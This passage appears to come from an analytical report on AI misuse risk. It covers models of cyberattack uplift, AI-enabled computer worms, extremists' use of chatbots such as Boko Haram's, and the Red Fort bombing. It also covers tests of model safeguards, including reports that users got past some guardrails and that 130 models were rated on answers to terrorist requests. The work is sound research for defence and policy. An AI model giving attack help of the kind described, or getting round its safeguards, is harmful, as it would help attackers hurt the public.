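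The reviewers also disagreed about whether training makes people more or less likely to attempt mass murder. Four thought that people with technical degrees were less likely to radicalise, partly because they tend to be better off, and two argued the opposite. The answer affects how much AI appears to increase the risk. If biologists had the same intent rate as science graduates today, the present risk would be about 0.05 per cent a year instead of 0.15. The hypothetical AI would then multiply the risk by about 19 instead of seven, though the final risk would still be close to 1 per cent.

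Intent and capability also amplify each other. In Righetti's simulations, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only science graduates' laboratory success rate rises, to 10 per cent, and below 33,000 if only their intent rate rises, to one per million. Raising both takes expected deaths above 100,000. A laboratory trial can measure only the success rate. Righetti thinks government agencies may be able to narrow down the intent rate, because they have non-public information about plots.

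### Whether lone attackers get too much attention

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) criticize the whole field, rather than Righetti's report, for focusing on lone attackers and neglecting states and terrorist groups. They add that tests for pandemic risk are a poor guide to chemical weapons or explosives, which involve different technical steps. Some companies publish pandemic test results but give no details about those other weapons. Someone who asks an AI system for help with a smaller attack may be rehearsing for a larger one, so a company that looks only for the worst case could miss an early warning.

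Hersman and Nelson think neither companies nor governments can fix this alone, because each lacks information the other has. They propose partnerships in which staff with security clearance would look at both the companies' data on suspicious users and the governments' classified intelligence about hostile groups and states.

Righetti states that he studied one narrow kind of misuse and that state programmes and better-funded groups need separate analysis. His estimate is therefore closer to a lower limit on the biological risk from such an AI system than to a total. He chose lone attackers because they are among the least likely to succeed today, which leaves AI more room to change what they can do. That is a good reason to study them, but it doesn't show that they are the most dangerous actors.

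A handful of organisations could pose as much risk as all lone attackers combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten organisations had the means to attempt an attack, that each had a 1 per cent chance of trying in a given year, and that one attempt in ten succeeded. The chance of a successful attack would be about 1 per cent a year, compared with about 0.8 per cent for lone attackers today on Righetti's central estimates. Statistics on degrees and wealth would not help estimate those numbers, so analysts would have to study each organisation individually.

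Mauroni, responding to Hersman and Nelson, doubts that either kind of actor has much reason to use AI in this way. An angry loner can buy a rifle, and a state with a weapons programme already has older agents that work. He challenges people who warn about terrorist groups to name one that has both the ability and the intent, and would rather governments gathered intelligence on particular actors than tried to regulate AI data centres. Breaking Defense (2026) similarly argues that terrorists and lone individuals are more likely to use AI to improve attacks with guns and explosives. Righetti partly agrees, suggesting that the appeal of easier methods is one reason so few would-be attackers would spend long on a biological weapon.

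## Cyberattacks: more attackers, more attacks or bigger targets

To start an epidemic, a lone attacker needs a laboratory, the skill to work in it and a very rare wish to kill, none of which is needed to steal money through a computer. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) give three reasons to expect AI to affect cyberattacks early. First, AI companies already train their models to write and understand code because customers pay for it, and the same skill helps people find flaws in software. Second, the work takes place on a computer, so there are no dangerous materials for a government to restrict. Third, until recently skilled people had to do most of the work, so a shortage of them limited the number of attacks.

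AI can therefore do the work that accounts for most of the cost of many cyberattacks, so cheaper AI can make these attacks possible for far more new actors than it would for a project that needs a laboratory.

Attackers also lose little when an attempt fails. A fraudster whose message goes unanswered can send another. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of working and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts give a 99 per cent chance of at least one success. An AI system that is usually wrong can still be useful to someone who can try that often.

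Profit motivates cybercrime. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, including spending on defence, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. In 2024 the FBI received 859,532 complaints about internet crime. Large numbers of people will clearly commit fraud if it pays, whereas biosecurity researchers have to infer how common harmful intent is from a handful of old plots.

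### Four ways to do more harm

AI could increase the harm from cyberattacks by bringing in new attackers, by letting each attacker make more attempts, by making each attempt likelier to succeed, or by putting larger targets within reach. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025, defines measures for these effects:

- Volume uplift is the number of attackers times the attempts each makes in a year, divided by the same product without AI. It covers both new attackers and extra attempts.
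- Efficacy uplift is the chance that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the chance without it.
- Target uplift is the extent to which attackers can move on to larger, richer and better-defended victims. It has no formula, so the researchers looked for it by comparing attacks on small and large organisations.

The yearly damage from cyberattacks is the number of attackers, times attempts per attacker, times the chance of success, times the damage per success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 attackers each make 20 attempts a year, one attempt in 50 succeeds, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The total is $20 million. If AI raises each of the four numbers by only half, the total rises about fivefold, to $101 million.

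### What the nine models found

The researchers built nine models, each combining a type of attacker, a type of victim and a type of attack. They first used police, industry and government data to estimate the yearly damage without useful AI. Then they asked how each number would change if attackers had full access to the best AI of late 2025, and to a future system able to solve every task in two sets of hacking exercises.

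For one model, the researchers put these questions to human experts. Nine of the 43 they approached took part. The nine made their estimates separately, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. This model alone required 50 estimates from each expert, so for wider coverage the researchers used simulated experts, five versions of the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 instructed to answer as different kinds of specialist. They combined the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation, which, like Righetti's, repeatedly draws each number at random from its range.

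With the AI of late 2025, expected damage rose in seven of the nine models. The table shows the main results for six of the attacks. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

| Attacker | Attack | Estimated change with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Fraudulent messages | Largest rise in damage of all nine models; many more attacks |
| Individual professional | Data theft | Many more attacks, but no better chance of success |
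| Criminal group | Ransomware against small firms | More attackers and many more successful attacks |
| Criminal group | Ransomware against large firms | Few extra attackers; lower expected damage |
| State such as North Korea or Iran | Disruption of infrastructure | Higher expected damage |
| Leading state | Espionage | Fewer attacks, and lower expected damage |

AI did not consistently favour weak or strong attackers, and none of the four numbers explained most of the increase across the models. Attempts per attacker was never the main driver, partly because the simulated experts expected frequent attacks to raise an attacker's risk of arrest. The evidence for target uplift was mixed. AI drew ransomware gangs towards small firms much more than large ones. The number of attackers aiming at large infrastructure sites grew faster than the number aiming at small ones, but successful attacks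 on large sites grew more slowly.

The fall in state espionage is probably partly an artefact of the method. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI of the time would hinder a skilled team, which is possible. But they also tended to replace wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetric ones, which can lower an average on its own. Suppose the estimate without AI is a 95 per cent chance of 10 attacks and a 5 per cent chance of 210, which averages 20. A simulated expert who expects AI to raise the most likely number from 10 to 12, but forgets the small chance of a very large number, will report an average of 12. The forecast then shows a fall of 40 per cent, even though the expert expected a rise.

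The simulated experts were also generally cautious. On the one model that both groups assessed, ransomware against small firms, the human experts predicted much larger increases in damage than the simulated experts did, possibly by more than a factor of ten. The other eight models may therefore understate the effect of AI. They are also out of date. In October 2025 the best AI solved about 55 per cent of one of the two sets of exercises, and by July 2026 the figure was about 93 per cent, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*. The other set remained mostly unsolved. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

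### Newcomers at the top mostly fail

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* divides the $500 billion of yearly damage among ten kinds of attack and five tiers of attacker, from low-skilled criminals to leading states. It estimates that damage would rise by about $68 billion a year if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. About $50 billion of the increase would come from the two lowest tiers, $18 billion from the middle tier, and only $0.25 billion from the two highest.

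The top tiers contribute so little because the paper assumes that AI attracts less skilled people to elite intrusion and that most of them fail. It assumes, without measurements, that established attackers succeed in 20 per cent of attempts against the best-defended organisations and newcomers in 1 per cent. For attacks on critical infrastructure, the assumed rates are 10 per cent and 0.2 per cent.

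The newcomers' low success rate has little effect on the total. If they succeeded as often as established attackers, the top two tiers would add about $3.6 billion instead of $0.25 billion, still only 5 per cent of the total. The paper also assumes that AI adds just 2 to 5 per cent more attempts at the top, compared with 10 to 20 per cent lower down. More importantly, it assumes that AI gives established elite attackers no significant help. They cause $90 billion of damage a year in the paper's baseline, so if AI made their attacks succeed a fifth more often, the damage would rise by $18 billion, as much as the whole middle tier adds. The calculation leaves out this performance effect.

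Others do expect strong actors to gain. *Threat Models* (2024), a chart by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, suggests that AI could let a technical non-expert run a complete attack, help a cybercrime organisation reach harder targets, and let a state find new kinds of attack and operate on a much larger scale.

In direct tests, AI has improved quickly at long attacks. The British government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to overcome. No model completed all 32 before 2026. That spring, GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. In the chain model, if all the steps were independent and equally hard, raising the chance of passing each step from about 95 per cent to about 98.4 per cent would triple the success rate from two in ten to six in ten.

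The result is harder to apply to real companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* uses the 60 per cent success rate for attacks on large firms. It also borrows the nine-model study's estimates for each stage of a ransomware attack on a small firm, which multiply to 8.4 per cent. The paper treats this sevenfold difference as an open question.

### One hard step and many willing people

A computer worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one machine to another. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate the risk from worms that destroy or lock data on a large scale. They conclude that creating the most powerful kind of attack code is much harder than everything else such a project requires. Their scenario assumes that an open-weight model without safeguards enables a quarter of individual professional hackers to create this code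 with three months of full-time work.

They also estimated how many attackers of each type exist and, with a small group of cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, how willing those attackers are to release such a worm. The last three columns give the chance that at least one attacker of that type would do so in a given year if able to.

| Attacker | Number | Most spent on one operation | Authors | Experts | Superforecasters |
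|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | About 1 million | $1,000 | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professional | 10,000–100,000 | $10,000 | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Organised group | 100–1,000 | $1 million | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| State such as North Korea or Iran | 10–50 | $10 million | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| Leading state | About 5 | $1 billion | 3% | 35% | 5% |

By Halstead and Righetti's figures, the actors least able to release a worm are the most likely to include someone who would, mainly because there are so many of them. If about five in every million hobbyists were willing, there would be a 99 per cent chance that a group of a million included at least one. That rate is more than 100 times the one Righetti assumed for science graduates and biological attacks. Halstead and Righetti think criminal groups would mostly hold back, because a worm that damages whole countries is bad for business, but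 the experts and superforecasters were far less sure.

One rough test came in April 2017, when somebody published powerful hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed. This removed the hardest step of an attack for everyone at once. Within two months North Korea and Russia had used the tools in the worms WannaCry and NotPetya, which by Halstead and Righetti's estimate caused about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively. Individual hackers had released many worms between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker, but in 2017 the two most damaging attacks came from states. Two months may have been too short for anyone else, or the remaining steps may have been harder for individuals than Halstead and Righetti assume.

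Under the AI scenario, the experts' median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 was 41 per cent, about 3.5 times their estimate without it. The superforecasters' median was 15 per cent, triple their estimate without the scenario. The experts expected the scenario to raise the total damage from all such worms from $15 billion to $67 billion a year, and the superforecasters expected a rise from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti find the starting figures implausible, because such worms have caused only about $1 billion of damage a year since 2009. In their own model, the scenario adds between roughly $1 billion and $10 billion of damage a year from the first major attack alone.

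Only eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered the first round of questions, and only four experts answered the second. The median expert expected the scenario to come true in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Both groups answered before Mythos Preview, and Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late. They find it hard to rule out that an unprotected open-weight model at Mythos Preview's level would be enough for the scenario to come true.

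### Why poorly defended organisations suffer first

An organisation's spending on security partly sets the feasibility threshold for attacking it. Murphy and Stone distinguish "leading-edge" organisations, such as the largest technology companies, which invest heavily and can change their defences quickly, from "trailing-edge" ones, which run old software, employ few security staff and are slow to install updates. In a British government survey they cite, only 19 per cent of businesses had given staff any cybersecurity training in the previous year.

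Most organisations with weak defences have escaped attack because they were not worth a skilled criminal's time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack on a small firm takes $5,000 of skilled labour and has a 2 per cent chance of bringing in $100,000. The expected return is $2,000, so a rational criminal leaves the firm alone. If AI cuts the labour to $500, the attack becomes profitable, even though the firm's defences and the chance of success have not changed. A bank that costs $1 million to attack, with the same odds and a possible gain of $10 million, becomes a profitable target only if the cost falls more than fivefold. Falling costs therefore make weakly defended firms worth attacking first, unless a better-defended victim offers a much larger prize.

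Murphy and Stone add that AI may make attackers harder to identify. Investigators often recognise a group by its habits and its reuse of old programs. An attack that AI has largely designed and run may contain fewer of these clues. This would reduce the risk of exposure, which has deterred many people who already had the skill to carry out attacks.

Organizations that know about the danger may still respond slowly. In 2017, attackers stole the records of about 148 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. Years earlier, the company's own audit had identified eight problems with how it installed updates. Equifax had a security department and a plan with deadlines, but it had not carried out the audit's recommendations.

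One objection is that criminals limit their attacks to avoid provoking governments. Murphy and Stone reply that such restraint becomes harder to maintain as more people join in, and that attackers often misjudge how much damage they will do. Small firms that rent their computers from a large technology company also get some protection from that company's security, without any effort of their own. Still, the prediction fits the nine models, in which AI increased ransomware attacks on small firms much more than on large ones.

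### What criminals and states have done

AI companies have published a growing number of cases in which people misused their systems. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes criminals who used AI coding agents to extort money and sold ransomware that AI had helped them write. According to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic warns its AI tool Claude is being used for extortion* (2025), the extortion affected 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, government bodies and religious institutions, and some demands exceeded $500,000. The ransomware sales resemble the older market in attacks for hire, in which a few sellers provide the skill their customers lack.

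The same report covers state-linked activity. North Koreans used AI to get and keep remote jobs under false pretences, and a Chinese actor used Claude at nearly every stage of its operations. Anthropic also blocked a North Korean attempt to distribute malware.

Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) in November 2025, a month before the nine models that predicted a fall in state espionage appeared. It attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the attackers targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) notes that they broke into only a small number of these organisations.

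If human labour was the only limit, a team that hands over 80 to 90 per cent of its work to AI can run five to ten times as many operations. The campaign is therefore better evidence of more attempts than of a higher success rate or larger targets, since states were already spying on big companies and governments. The extortion case also suggests more attempts. Neither case shows an attacker reaching a kind of victim that similar attackers could not reach before.

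Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns. Murphy and Stone cite a 2024 assessment by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which predicted that AI would increase the threat from both states and non-state actors.

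These reports cannot show which type of actor uses AI most, because a developer sees only what people do with its own models and is more likely to catch careless users than careful ones. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines does not appear in the developer's records, though that model will be some months behind the best. The reports are evidence that attackers use AI, but they don't measure uplift, because they rarely show what the attackers would have achieved without AI.

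### A price for expert work

An attack that relies on an unknown software flaw takes expertise both to find the flaw and to write a program that exploits it. Halstead and Righetti report that AI became good at finding flaws sooner than at writing programs to exploit them. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in a popular web browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious. The browser's developer took part, so in this case the search helped the defenders.

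Anthropic also asked the model to write programs that would exploit those flaws. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 in total, or about $2,000 for each of the two programs that worked. Both worked only in a test environment that lacked some of a modern browser's protections.

Halstead and Righetti define a hobbyist as someone who can spend up to $1,000 on an operation, and an individual professional as someone who can spend $10,000. A $4,000 bill is therefore too high for a hobbyist but not for a professional. If the price fell 13-fold in a year, the average rate that Roodman and Bye found for AI, it would drop to about $300, which the roughly one million hobbyists could afford.

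Those hobbyists might still be unable to repeat the result. The bill doesn't include the time and training of the people who set up the test, and an attacker would face the protections that the test left out.

A new model can also do work that the old one could not do, however much an attacker spent. Halstead and Righetti write that AI became dramatically better at exploiting flaws with Mythos Preview. When they finished their report, Anthropic had not publicly released a version without strong safeguards, so an outsider could not simply have bought the same help.

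## How extremists have used AI so far

Violent extremists use many of the same AI systems as criminals and state hackers, but researchers know much less about what extremists gain from them. The evidence comes mainly from interviews, police statements and court documents. Like the AI companies' reports on cyberattacks, these sources can show that someone used a chatbot, but rarely whether it made that person more capable. As more people use chatbots, more plotters will too, even if doing so gives them no advantage.

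### Propaganda

The clearest savings for extremists have been in propaganda. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), a brief from an American think tank, notes that extremists once needed printing presses, translators and secret distribution networks. AI now does the translation and much of the design work at very little cost. Synthetic newsreaders also reduce exposure, since police cannot identify them by face or voice. The Afghan branch of Islamic State has broadcast bulletins with them, and has reportedly held AI courses for its propaganda staff since 2023.

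Extremist movements use the same AI tools in different ways. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) compares four kinds of extremist. Jihadists mostly avoided gore and human faces in their AI images, preferring religious symbols. The extreme right made jokes and memes, some of which drew thousands of reactions on platforms like TikTok.

Translation programs and photo editors could have done part of this work, though a search engine could not. AI has saved extremists labour, but nobody has shown that it has brought them more recruits. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* (2026), an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, argues that attention is the scarce resource. Everyone else can use AI to produce more material too, so each piece of propaganda has more to compete with.

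### Boko Haram

The most detailed account of an armed group's use of AI concerns Boko Haram, the jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009. Juelich (2026) writes in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that former members told her they began using AI years ago. Her study draws on 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. It found that both main factions used AI for help with weapons, planning, security and reviewing past missions.

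Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* dates the start of this use to 2023. If that is right, the group adopted chatbots within about a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, much faster than political groups took up dynamite.

Each of the group's factions also set up its own AI unit, and The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes leading members watching a demonstration on a big screen. This organisation may explain how AI use spread in a region where few people have internet connections. In Chad, where Boko Haram also operates, only 13 per cent of people were online in 2025. A few connected members can pass on what they learn to the rest of an organised group, whereas a lone individual needs their own connection.

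So many first-hand accounts make it very likely that Boko Haram used AI regularly. It is much less certain that AI made its attacks deadlier. The interviews record what former members remember and believe, and people who left the group may differ from those who stayed. Nobody has compared units that used AI with similar units that did not.

The former members mostly described how AI made planning and technical learning easier. One told Juelich, "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). But The Decoder reports that eighteen fighters died while training for a manoeuvre that one faction had prepared with AI's help.

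The fighters could have found some of the general information with a search engine. A chatbot can also respond to a particular problem as the user describes it, and a former member quoted by ADF Magazine said that people could ask their questions aloud, which may matter a good deal to fighters who read poorly. Some uplift in solving practical problems is therefore plausible, though nobody has measured it. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that Juelich herself acknowledges the study's limits, and that today's uplift may be confined to planning and troubleshooting.

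Boko Haram was already capable of the kinds of attack it carries out, so AI mainly helps it carry them out better. Juelich describes the group's use of AI as still conventional. Some former members said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, which she treats as a warning about what it might try with better systems.

### The Red Fort explosion

In November 2025 a car exploded near the Red Fort in Delhi, killing more than a dozen people. According to CSIS, a charge sheet that India's National Investigation Agency filed in May 2026 reportedly says that the main accused, who had links to al-Qaeda's South Asian branch, used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making explosive weapons. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports a similar finding from Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that counters terrorist activity online.

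The explosion is established, but the use of ChatGPT is an allegation by investigators. Tech Against Terrorism's later finding may rely on the charge sheet, so the two reports are not necessarily independent.

If the allegation is true, AI made technical learning easier for the attackers. But the charge sheet reportedly also names YouTube, which novices in the Active Site trial preferred to any single AI model. Neither report establishes that the attack would have failed, or even taken longer, without the chatbot.

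### Lone attackers and small plots

In late August 2026, police in Montreal arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack with an extremist motive. They allege that the teenager used AI in the potential planning, according to *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, an October 2026 analysis from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism. The police have not disclosed what the AI contributed, so nobody outside the investigation can yet judge whether a search engine would have been as useful.

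ICCT has identified at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI, or about one every two months. It analysed twelve cases in all. These cases show that such use is no longer a novelty, but the count is a poor guide to how common it is. Investigators can find AI use only in the plots they discover, and both they and AI companies probably catch careless users more often than careful ones.

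Small Wars Journal (2025) describes a separate database of plots and attacks from 2025, in which people used AI to learn, to visualize an attack and to refine their plans through conversation. A search engine can also help people learn, but it can't hold a conversation or draw an imagined scene. Attackers have little need for such pictures, however.

AI seems to have played only a small part in several attacks. According to the German broadcaster DW, a 16-year-old who stabbed classmates at a school in Pirkkala, Finland, in May 2025 had written a manifesto with ChatGPT's help. The chatbot saved the attacker some writing, which affects propaganda more than the ability to hurt anyone. VOX-Pol also lists the January 2025 explosion in Las Vegas among attacks with documented AI use. The man responsible was a serving American special forces soldier, so he had far more relevant training than most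 lone attackers before he used a chatbot.

Chatbots may matter more as a substitute for other people. Islamic State used to have "virtual planners", members in conflict zones who contacted sympathisers over social media and urged them to attack. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, told DW that lone actors have to some extent turned to AI for that support, though he would not say it has replaced humans. A plotter who relies on a chatbot also avoids the risk that supposed accomplices are undercover agents, as Rezwan Ferdaus's were, though the company that runs the chatbot may keep a record of the conversation.

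AI can also support extremists by encouraging them. Police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail at Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021. He and a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend, a role no search engine could have played, had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth. Such conversations may affect intent, which trials of uplift do not measure. The West Point article warns against reading too much into such cases, because people become terrorists through a complicated social process in which technology is rarely the cause.

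### A gradual change or a head start

CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", mainly because most groups avoid risky innovation. A failed experiment can waste scarce money or lead the police to them. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80 per cent of terrorist attacks in the past decade. AI also does little about stress, inexperience and poor organisation, which ruin many attacks. CSIS therefore predicts a modest gain in competence among less skilled attackers rather than a surge in sophisticated attacks.

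A small increase in a group's success rate can do a lot of damage if the group attacks often. Suppose, as an invented example, that an armed group makes 200 attacks a year and AI raises its success rate from 50 to 55 per cent. That adds ten successful attacks a year. The same improvement for a lone attacker who tries once adds an average of only 0.05 successful attacks. Small gains therefore favour organisations like Boko Haram, at least until AI brings in many more lone attackers.

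The West Point article, like CSIS, finds gains in efficiency but little evidence of new capabilities. CSIS quotes the article, so the two are not entirely independent. The article appeared in May 2026, before Juelich's study, and attributes the limited uptake of AI partly to groups' worries about surveillance and legitimacy. Boko Haram seems to have used AI much more widely than that would suggest.

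Juelich disagrees, arguing that terrorist groups recognised what AI could do for them long before governments began to respond. In November 2026, she writes, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable attack plans for its investigators. ICCT says the Boko Haram research shows how easily groups can get past "all guardrails", but Juelich's own wording, as ADF Magazine quotes it, is that users got past "some safeguards". Her wording is safer to rely on, and it leaves open whether the safeguards that held covered the most dangerous requests.

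Some evidence suggests that safeguards are weakest against the attacks extremists most often attempt. Breaking Defense argues that AI companies have done much less about conventional attacks than about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) says that the American government's testing agreements with the major AI companies cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also says that there seem to be no plans to systematically measure how leading models respond to requests for help with terrorism.

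Separating how quickly extremists adopt AI from how much they gain from it resolves much of this disagreement. Boko Haram could have adopted AI quickly and found ways past some safeguards while gaining only a little from it. Broekaert and Clarke, who write about Islamic State's use of AI, take a middle position, accepting that new technologies have often strengthened terrorists but rejecting the assumption that each one transforms terrorism.

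CSIS and Juelich disagree mainly about what will happen as the models improve. CSIS extrapolates from a long history of groups that were cautious about new technology, and Juelich from one group that was unusually keen on it. The history covers far more cases, but none of the earlier technologies could answer questions about its own use.

### What a test of safeguards can measure

Tech Against Terrorism has tested how AI models respond to the kinds of requests a terrorist might make. In its larger test, it rated the answers of more than 130 models to hundreds of requests. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported in October 2026 that three in five models failed. A model failed if it gave even one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100 overall.

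A model can fail this test while refusing almost every request, so the result doesn't mean that models answered three in five of the requests. In an invented example, a model that receives 300 requests on mass-casualty subjects, with a 0.3 per cent chance of fully answering each one, would answer at least one and fail the test about 59 per cent of the time. The strict rule still makes sense because a plotter can rephrase a question or try another model. The most permissive model that gives correct answers therefore matters more to a plotter than the share of models that fail.

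In an earlier run, about a third of 27 models gave helpful responses. Most of those models were open-weight, and the testers asked each question once without following up, so a persistent user might have got more help. The second test covered many more models, so the change from a third to three in five isn't evidence that models are getting worse.

Both tests measure whether a model answers. Neither they nor the Government Accountability Office's exercise, as Juelich describes it, had a comparison group using a search engine. A model can fail such a test by repeating what is already on a website, and one that passes can still help someone whose questions look innocent.

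### Predictions about a first major attack

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, examines in advance how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack. Juelich co-wrote the paper, so it is not a fully independent check on her view of the threat.

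Stephen Casper explained the general approach to the Harvard Gazette, in an interview by Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. An attack counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The authors chose these thresholds because some AI laws use them. Casper thinks that two features of such an attack are predictable:

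- The harm will probably come from a biological, chemical or cyber attack, the areas that AI companies and government institutes already watch most closely.
- The attacker will probably have used either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one.

Past attacks suggest that the three kinds of harm are not equally likely to reach the threshold. The NotPetya worm easily passed it, although a state released the worm and many people would not call that terrorism. Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attacks probably passed it too, but the anthrax letters fell well short. A bombing or mass shooting could also pass it, and because extremists mostly use guns and bombs, the first AI-assisted attack to do so may be conventional. Such an attack would count against Casper's first expectation but would not test the nine predictions, which cover only the other three kinds of harm.

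The expectation that attackers will use an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one is harder to prove wrong. Only an attack that used a well-safeguarded closed model would contradict it, and after a disaster hardly anyone would describe that model's safeguards as good. A fair test would require someone to rate the safeguards of each leading model now, before anyone knows which one an attacker will use. Investigators might also never identify an open-weight model that the attacker ran privately and then deleted, whereas the developer of a closed model may still have the conversation.

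Anyone counting AI-enabled attacks will also have to decide which ones qualify. If nearly everyone uses chatbots, nearly every future attacker will have used one for something, perhaps only to translate a message or write a manifesto. A stricter rule would count an attack only if it would probably have failed, or done much less harm, without AI. Investigators would then have to estimate how much AI helped in each case, and the public evidence in the Red Fort case is still not good enough for that.

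## How defences push the cost back up

The argument that cheaper AI leads to more harm assumes that attackers' costs fall faster than defenders can raise them. But AI can also lower what defenders must pay to make an attack harder by a given amount. If AI cuts the cost of a fraud to a tenth but also helps banks raise that cost tenfold, the feasibility threshold ends up where it started. If the banks can only double it, the fraud still costs a fifth of what it did originally.

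Even a modest increase in cost can exclude many actors. If actors' resources follow a power law with an exponent of 1.5, doubling the cost of a goal removes about 65 per cent of the capable actors, leaving the richest. Adding a step to a project is just as selective, since it stops most weak actors but few strong ones.

### Which actors each defence stops

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests. The company can also watch for suspicious use, close accounts and check who its customers are. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting software flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Refusals mean an attacker needs more time and skill, and registration makes the attacker easier to identify.

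These safeguards hold back weak actors far more than states. An extra $10,000 per operation would be ten times the most a hobbyist could spend under Halstead and Righetti's definitions, but only 1 per cent of an organised group's limit and 0.001 per cent of a leading state's. If a chatbot refuses to help a beginner, they may have nobody else to ask, while a state employs specialists and can run a model on its own machines. Monitoring can still expose a state that uses a hosted model for convenience, as it did when Anthropic caught the Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude in the 2025 espionage campaign.

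Controls on physical materials and services remain useful against projects that need a laboratory or workshop, even as AI makes information easier to get. Companies that make DNA to order can check both the customer and the order, and European Union law restricts the sale of some explosive ingredients to the public. These controls mostly stop lone individuals and small groups with no legitimate reason to buy. They do less against insiders, who have a legitimate reason, and states, which can often make what they cannot buy.

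Detection makes harmful projects riskier for the people behind them, and it works best against projects that take a long time or involve many people and purchases. AI can also help with detection. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview helped a bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer.

Deterrence works only on attackers who have something to lose. It can restrain criminals who want to enjoy their profits, organisations that want to survive, and states that fear retaliation, provided investigators can identify the attacker. It would not restrain Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the actors who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

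Measures that reduce the harm of a successful attack work against every type of actor, and they can also remove a financial motive. In the earlier invented example, AI cut the cost of attacking a small firm to $500, for an expected return of $2,000. If good backups mean that only one victim in five pays, the expected return drops to $400 and the attack loses money. An attacker who wants destruction rather than money would still attack, but would achieve less.

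### Using the time before a capability spreads

Safeguards on a hosted model limit access to an ability only until an open-weight model offers it too. AISI points out that developers cannot take back published weights. It describes the lag between closed and open models, currently a matter of months, as time for defenders to prepare.

Before today's open-weight models existed, Pilz and colleagues made the general argument for using this time. Because the largest developers usually reach a dangerous capability first, they can find it through testing while few others have it. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of the paper, Heim and Pilz call the interval before the capability spreads the "critical period". Developers can use it to warn governments, which can then assess the danger, and to build defences with their leading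 models. They can also run more copies of a model than a poorer attacker could. By the time weaker actors get the capability, their targets should be harder to attack.

A poor actor that had to train its own model might wait years. Open-weight releases shorten the critical period to months, because once one developer catches up, it can give everyone else its model.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. It did so because, according to a company statement quoted by Security Affairs, no developer, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a head start over malicious actors.

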